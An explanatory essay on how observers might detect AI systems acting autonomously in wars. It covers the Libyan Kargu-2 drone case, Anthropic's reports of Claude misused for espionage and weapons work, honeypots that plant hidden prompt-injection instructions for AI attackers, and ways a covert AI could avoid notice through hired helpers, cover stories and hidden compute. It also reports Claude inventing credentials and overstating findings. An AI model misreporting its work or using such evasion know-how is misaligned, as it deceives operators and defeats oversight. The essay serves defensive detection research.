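UN investigators have already had to consider whether a machine chose its own targets. In spring 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli, helped by Turkey, drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that attacks by diving at its target. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

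*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints an analysis by The Verge, which noted that the panel never stated outright that a machine acting without supervision had killed anyone. Several news outlets had nonetheless suggested that a robot might have hunted people on its own for the first time. The panel's "or" leaves open whether remotely piloted drones made the attacks. A drone programmed to work without a connection may also have had one that day. The "significant casualties" in the panel's text seem to be Haftar's air defence systems, although The Verge took them to be his troops. A few pages later, the panel listed the same Kargu-2 as a "loitering munition", a name for weapons that wait over an area for a target, some of which date from the 1980s.

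Experts disagreed about the passage. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used AI to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could do this but doubted that anyone knew whether it had. He also noted that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn said the drone was capable of attacking people autonomously, but it was not known whether it had done so.

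The manufacturer's chief executive said that an operator has to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes Demir, a Turkish official, as saying that the armed forces had clear procedures for issuing the final order. Both had an interest in denying an autonomous attack. The company had advertised the drone's ability to attack autonomously, which makes the panel's suspicion harder to dismiss but doesn't show what happened in Libya.

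The panel's evidence was probably too weak to settle whether the drone had acted autonomously. For this part of the war, the panel listed confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, published research and social media. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* points out that the panel worked mostly from a distance because of the war and the pandemic, and that it is hard to see how anyone could establish full autonomy without intercepting the drones' radio signals. Radio silence would have suggested that the drone was operating on its own, but an open link wouldn't have shown that an operator had used it to choose the target. The drone's memory, if it survived the explosion, might have shown more.

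Kallenborn told The Verge that, from the ground, a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that more information might not have made the story much clearer. The drones could probably pick out moving objects but not plan or weigh the law, and the people who programmed them for the mission exercised a kind of control. This is a fair point about definitions, but it would still have been useful to know whether anybody was watching the screen.

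### What a model provider can see

The company that runs an AI model may have a record of what people asked it to do. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found evidence of this kind for a spying campaign by a group that it said was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them.

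Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness, write code to exploit it and explore the network beyond, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. Claude also made things up. It reported stolen passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

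Anthropic judged that the AI was working largely on its own because the pace reached several operations a second and there was a large mismatch between the data going in and the text coming out. The victims had much less evidence. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available security-testing tools, which human hackers use too, and an ordinary script can also send several requests a second. A victim's technicians could have found the intrusion and correctly blamed a foreign intelligence service without suspecting that an AI had done most of the work.

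Outsiders can't check the 80 to 90 per cent figure without the logs, and Anthropic has some interest in showing how capable its models are. But it was also disclosing that spies had misused its product, which it had good reason to play down. By September 2026 it was reporting that attackers in every class it investigated had adopted this way of working.

The later report includes a case from Yemen, a divided country, where Anthropic found a group in the north using Claude in place of software engineers on three missile and rocket programmes, one with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. The group gave separate copies of Claude different jobs, such as doing research, writing code and reviewing it. A test firing of a guided rocket apparently failed, and within hours the group's engineers asked Claude why.

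Anthropic says governments, UN panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered this kind of work from recovered hardware and public sources. The UN's Yemen panel traced a drone engine that way, but it probably wouldn't have learned of a failed rocket test in territory it couldn't enter. But Anthropic says its own view of the Yemeni programme was limited, and its safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group had also built simulation software that runs offline, so banning the group's accounts did not end its work.

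An AI provider can monitor the use of only its own models. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that figure does not show how many people were using a competitor's model or running one themselves. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local AI models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned him, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

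### Decoys for AI attackers

Observers without access to a provider's logs can set up decoys. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoys meant to distinguish AI agents from ordinary attack software and from people. The researchers put deliberately weak servers online and hid instructions to AI models in the welcome message, in some files and in the replies to common commands. A model might obey by running a meaningless command that nobody else would have a reason to type.

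Ordinary attack software can't understand such an instruction, but a curious person might follow it, so the researchers also measured how fast each visitor responded:

| Visitor | Follows the hidden instruction | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|
| Attack software | No | Under 1.7 seconds |
| AI agent | Often | Under 1.7 seconds |
| Person | Occasionally | Several seconds or more |

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential AI agents. One visitor followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought the visitor was probably a person, though they could not rule out a slow AI. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project, gave an earlier count of seven potential agents, plus one that passed both tests.

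By December 2025, Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones, or about one potential agent per 1.2 million interactions. The 14 cases came from only seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers. The dashboard placed them in India, Thailand, Hong Kong, Poland, Lithuania and Singapore. None of these places is a collapsed state, but an address identifies only the machine that made the connection. An AI working for someone in Libya could connect through a server in Poland.

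These counts stop in December 2025, and AI-assisted attacks have become more common since then. The counts for 2025 are also probably too low, because the decoys covered only one type of remote login and newer models are better at spotting and refusing hidden instructions.

A successor avoids that problem by not relying on hidden instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that hand over something an attacker wants, such as login details, only after the attacker writes some ordinary text. For example, the attacker might have to explain a planned change to a server, as an employee would. Software can then compare the text with samples from known models, because models differ in wording and organization.

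This method, combined with the name the attacker gave for itself, picked the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for a random guess. The names could mislead, since 13 of the 15 models gave the name of the same outdated version of Claude at least once. In a separate test, the researchers picked the right harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands, out of four in 92 per cent of attacks.

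The researchers tested their own agents against their own decoys, and the results may be worse against real attackers using unfamiliar models. Still, the method could be considerably better than relying on luck, as in a campaign cited by Pasquini and colleagues, where the security firm Palo Alto Networks identified the model and the harness from logs the attacker had accidentally left exposed. Other teams are working on related decoys. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), for example, describes one that lures AI attackers into an isolated "shadow" system.

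None of these decoys can show who set the goal. Even identifying the model that typed the commands would not be enough, because the same model could type the same commands for a criminal, for an agent that had strayed from its task, or for an AI with no human behind it.

### One real case among 10,000

Even a good test for autonomous AI would mostly produce false alarms, because the thing it looks for is probably very rare. Imagine that outside observers collect 10,000 anomalies from a country at war in a year, including odd payments, unexplained power use and unfamiliar attack traffic. An AI acting for itself caused one of them. A test catches 90 per cent of such cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

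real cases flagged: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

chance that a flagged case is real: 0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9 per cent

The test flags about 101 anomalies, and each has less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of being the real one. If an analyst needed a week to investigate each, all of them would take two years. For a flagged anomaly to have an even chance of being real, the test would have to wrongly flag only about one anomaly in 11,000.

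A second test that is equally accurate and independent of the first would change the picture a great deal:

real cases flagged twice: 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81

false alarms flagged twice: 100 × 0.01 = 1

chance that a case flagged twice is real: 0.81 / (0.81 + 1) ≈ 45 per cent

The analyst now has about two cases to investigate instead of 101, but the chance of missing the real case rises from 10 to 19 per cent. A third independent test would make a flagged case about 99 per cent likely to be real, but would raise the chance of a miss to 27 per cent.

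It is hard to make two tests independent. If both look for fast, round-the-clock activity, both will flag the same ordinary script. If the second test repeated half of the first one's mistakes, about 50 false alarms would remain, and a case flagged by both would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being real. Reworr and Volkov chose their two tests sensibly, because each addresses an explanation that the other leaves open. Ordinary software fails the test of following instructions, and people fail the test of speed.

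People who use AI as a tool make the problem worse. Suppose they caused 200 of the 10,000 anomalies, and that the tests detect AI of any kind. The first test would flag about 180 of these cases, and the second would flag about 162 of those again, along with the one false alarm. The chance that a case flagged twice was an AI acting for itself would then be only 0.5 per cent. More tests for AI wouldn't help much, because the 162 cases do involve AI. The analyst would need a test for whether a person was directing the AI, and nobody seems to have one that works from outside.

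Real numbers would also be less certain than these, because researchers would need confirmed cases of autonomous AI systems to measure how often a test misses them.

### Would size give it away?

One view is that an AI system with serious ambitions couldn't stay hidden. It would need chips, which only a few companies make, and electricity to run them. It would also need money, and every payment would give a bank or exchange another chance to ask questions.

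The people an AI system hires may be the weakest point in its secrecy. If each has a 5 per cent chance a year of telling someone who reports it, the chance of at least one report in a year is about 14 per cent with three people and nearly 80 per cent with 30 (1 − 0.95³⁰). Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking compliance with AI agreements, and their reasoning probably applies to hired helpers as well as to company staff.

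The opposing view is that war offers a human explanation for each of these traces. A generator behind a guarded wall could belong to a militia, and large untraceable payments could come from smugglers. An employer who never appears on camera could be hiding for the same reasons as North Korea's IT workers. Sophisticated methods used to suggest that a government was behind an attack, but Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide to who is responsible. A recruit who talked might report only that a foreign company had paid him to look after some computers.

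AI can also help invent the human explanation. Anthropic found an operation, which it linked with high confidence to UAE officials, that used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organization. An AI wrote complete testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with no mention of the UAE. Anthropic could not confirm that anyone delivered it. People were using the AI in this case, but such testimony could mislead UN investigators, who rely heavily on witnesses in Sudan, whoever was behind it.

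Both views are partly right. There is good reason to think that someone would notice a large system, especially one that owned its hardware. There is much less reason to think that they would recognize it as an AI, since most observers in a war are looking for armies, smugglers and thieves. A smaller system would also be harder to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten note that small facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer records. They found that finding hidden computing was the first of the parts of an AI agreement they examined to become unworkable as the amounts involved shrank. Their analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which anyone can buy.

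If an AI system ran on rented servers, the cloud company could find it more easily than anyone watching the country could. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every running copy of a model, and suggest keeping the model's weights (the files needed to run it) inside a closely watched data center. That can't help with models whose weights are already public.

### Reporting categories and a route to the providers

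Observers would be more likely to recognize an AI if they had an agreed way to record the possibility. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, already runs a monitor that sorts news reports into AI "incidents", which have caused harm, and "hazards", which plausibly could. OECD's *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025) counts an export of the Kargu as a hazard because the article it drew on described no specific harm. The AI Incident Database has an entry on the Libyan attack.

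These labels deal mainly with harm, while the dispute in Libya was about who or what had decided to attack. Outside observers should record separately whether an AI was involved, who set its goal, who approved the particular action, and how strong the evidence is on each point, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. The Libya panel could then have recorded that the Kargu-2 could choose targets, that nobody knew whether it had done so, and that radio intercepts or the drone's memory might settle the question. News coverage might have been less sensational as a result.

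Shared records would also give researchers a first rough idea of how common such cases are. But an armed group might blame a machine for its own crimes, much as governments and their opponents now dismiss real photographs as fakes. The category should therefore never replace the name of whoever deployed the weapon or the software.

UN interviewers could improve their chances of recognizing an AI system by adding a few questions. They might ask anyone who worked for an unseen employer how the instructions arrived, whether replies came at all hours, and whether anyone had ever heard the employer speak or met them in person. The answers in a single case wouldn't prove much, but the same odd pattern in several towns would be worth following up.

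Observers also need a model provider they can ask about an attack. A foreign cyber team may have the time of the attack, an internet address and some text that the attacker wrote, but not the instructions behind them. The provider may have those instructions without knowing what happened at the target. Sanctions panels send serial numbers to engine makers, and they could similarly send a model provider the time of an attack and a sample of the text. They might be able to use the method in *Say Shibboleth* to decide which provider to ask first.

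Providers already exchange tips. Anthropic found a network of fake political accounts in Kenya after its competitor OpenAI warned it about a user who kept returning to OpenAI's platform. Anthropic also passes information to governments and industry partners. A regular route for tips from UN panels, university labs and national CSIRTs would need stricter rules, because a government at war could use it to unmask a journalist or an activist. A neutral body could check each request, and the provider could at first say only whether it had found a match. The provider would also have to keep the relevant logs during the review.

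A "no" from one provider would rule out only that provider's models. Some companies may be slow to confirm that their product did the damage, so an outside auditor might have to repeat the search. If the attacker was running a public model on a few machines in Benghazi, no provider would have logs, and investigators would need to get hold of the machines.
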